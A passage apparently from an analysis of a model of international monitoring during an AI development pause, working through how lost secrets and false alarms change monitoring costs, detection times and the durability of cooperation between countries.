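Gan's monitoring cost includes resources but not the loss of secrets. Suppose each country, on joining, lost secrets worth 0.3, a fifth of what it gains from cooperating, regardless of what happened next. The highest monitoring cost either would accept would fall to 1.2/27, the shortest workable window would rise to about 8.6 months, and cooperation would last only about a year. More intrusive access might lower the cost of finding a cheat, but it would be worthwhile only if the saving exceeded the value of the secrets exposed.

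The model also assumes that every finding is true. At the start of the pause, the least monitoring that deters cheating would take about 31 months on average to detect it. If honest sites produced one false alarm a year, an alarm in any given month would be only about 1.4 times as likely with cheating as without it. A government that resumed the race at the first alarm would usually be responding to a fault, so governments would need the ladder despite the time it takes.
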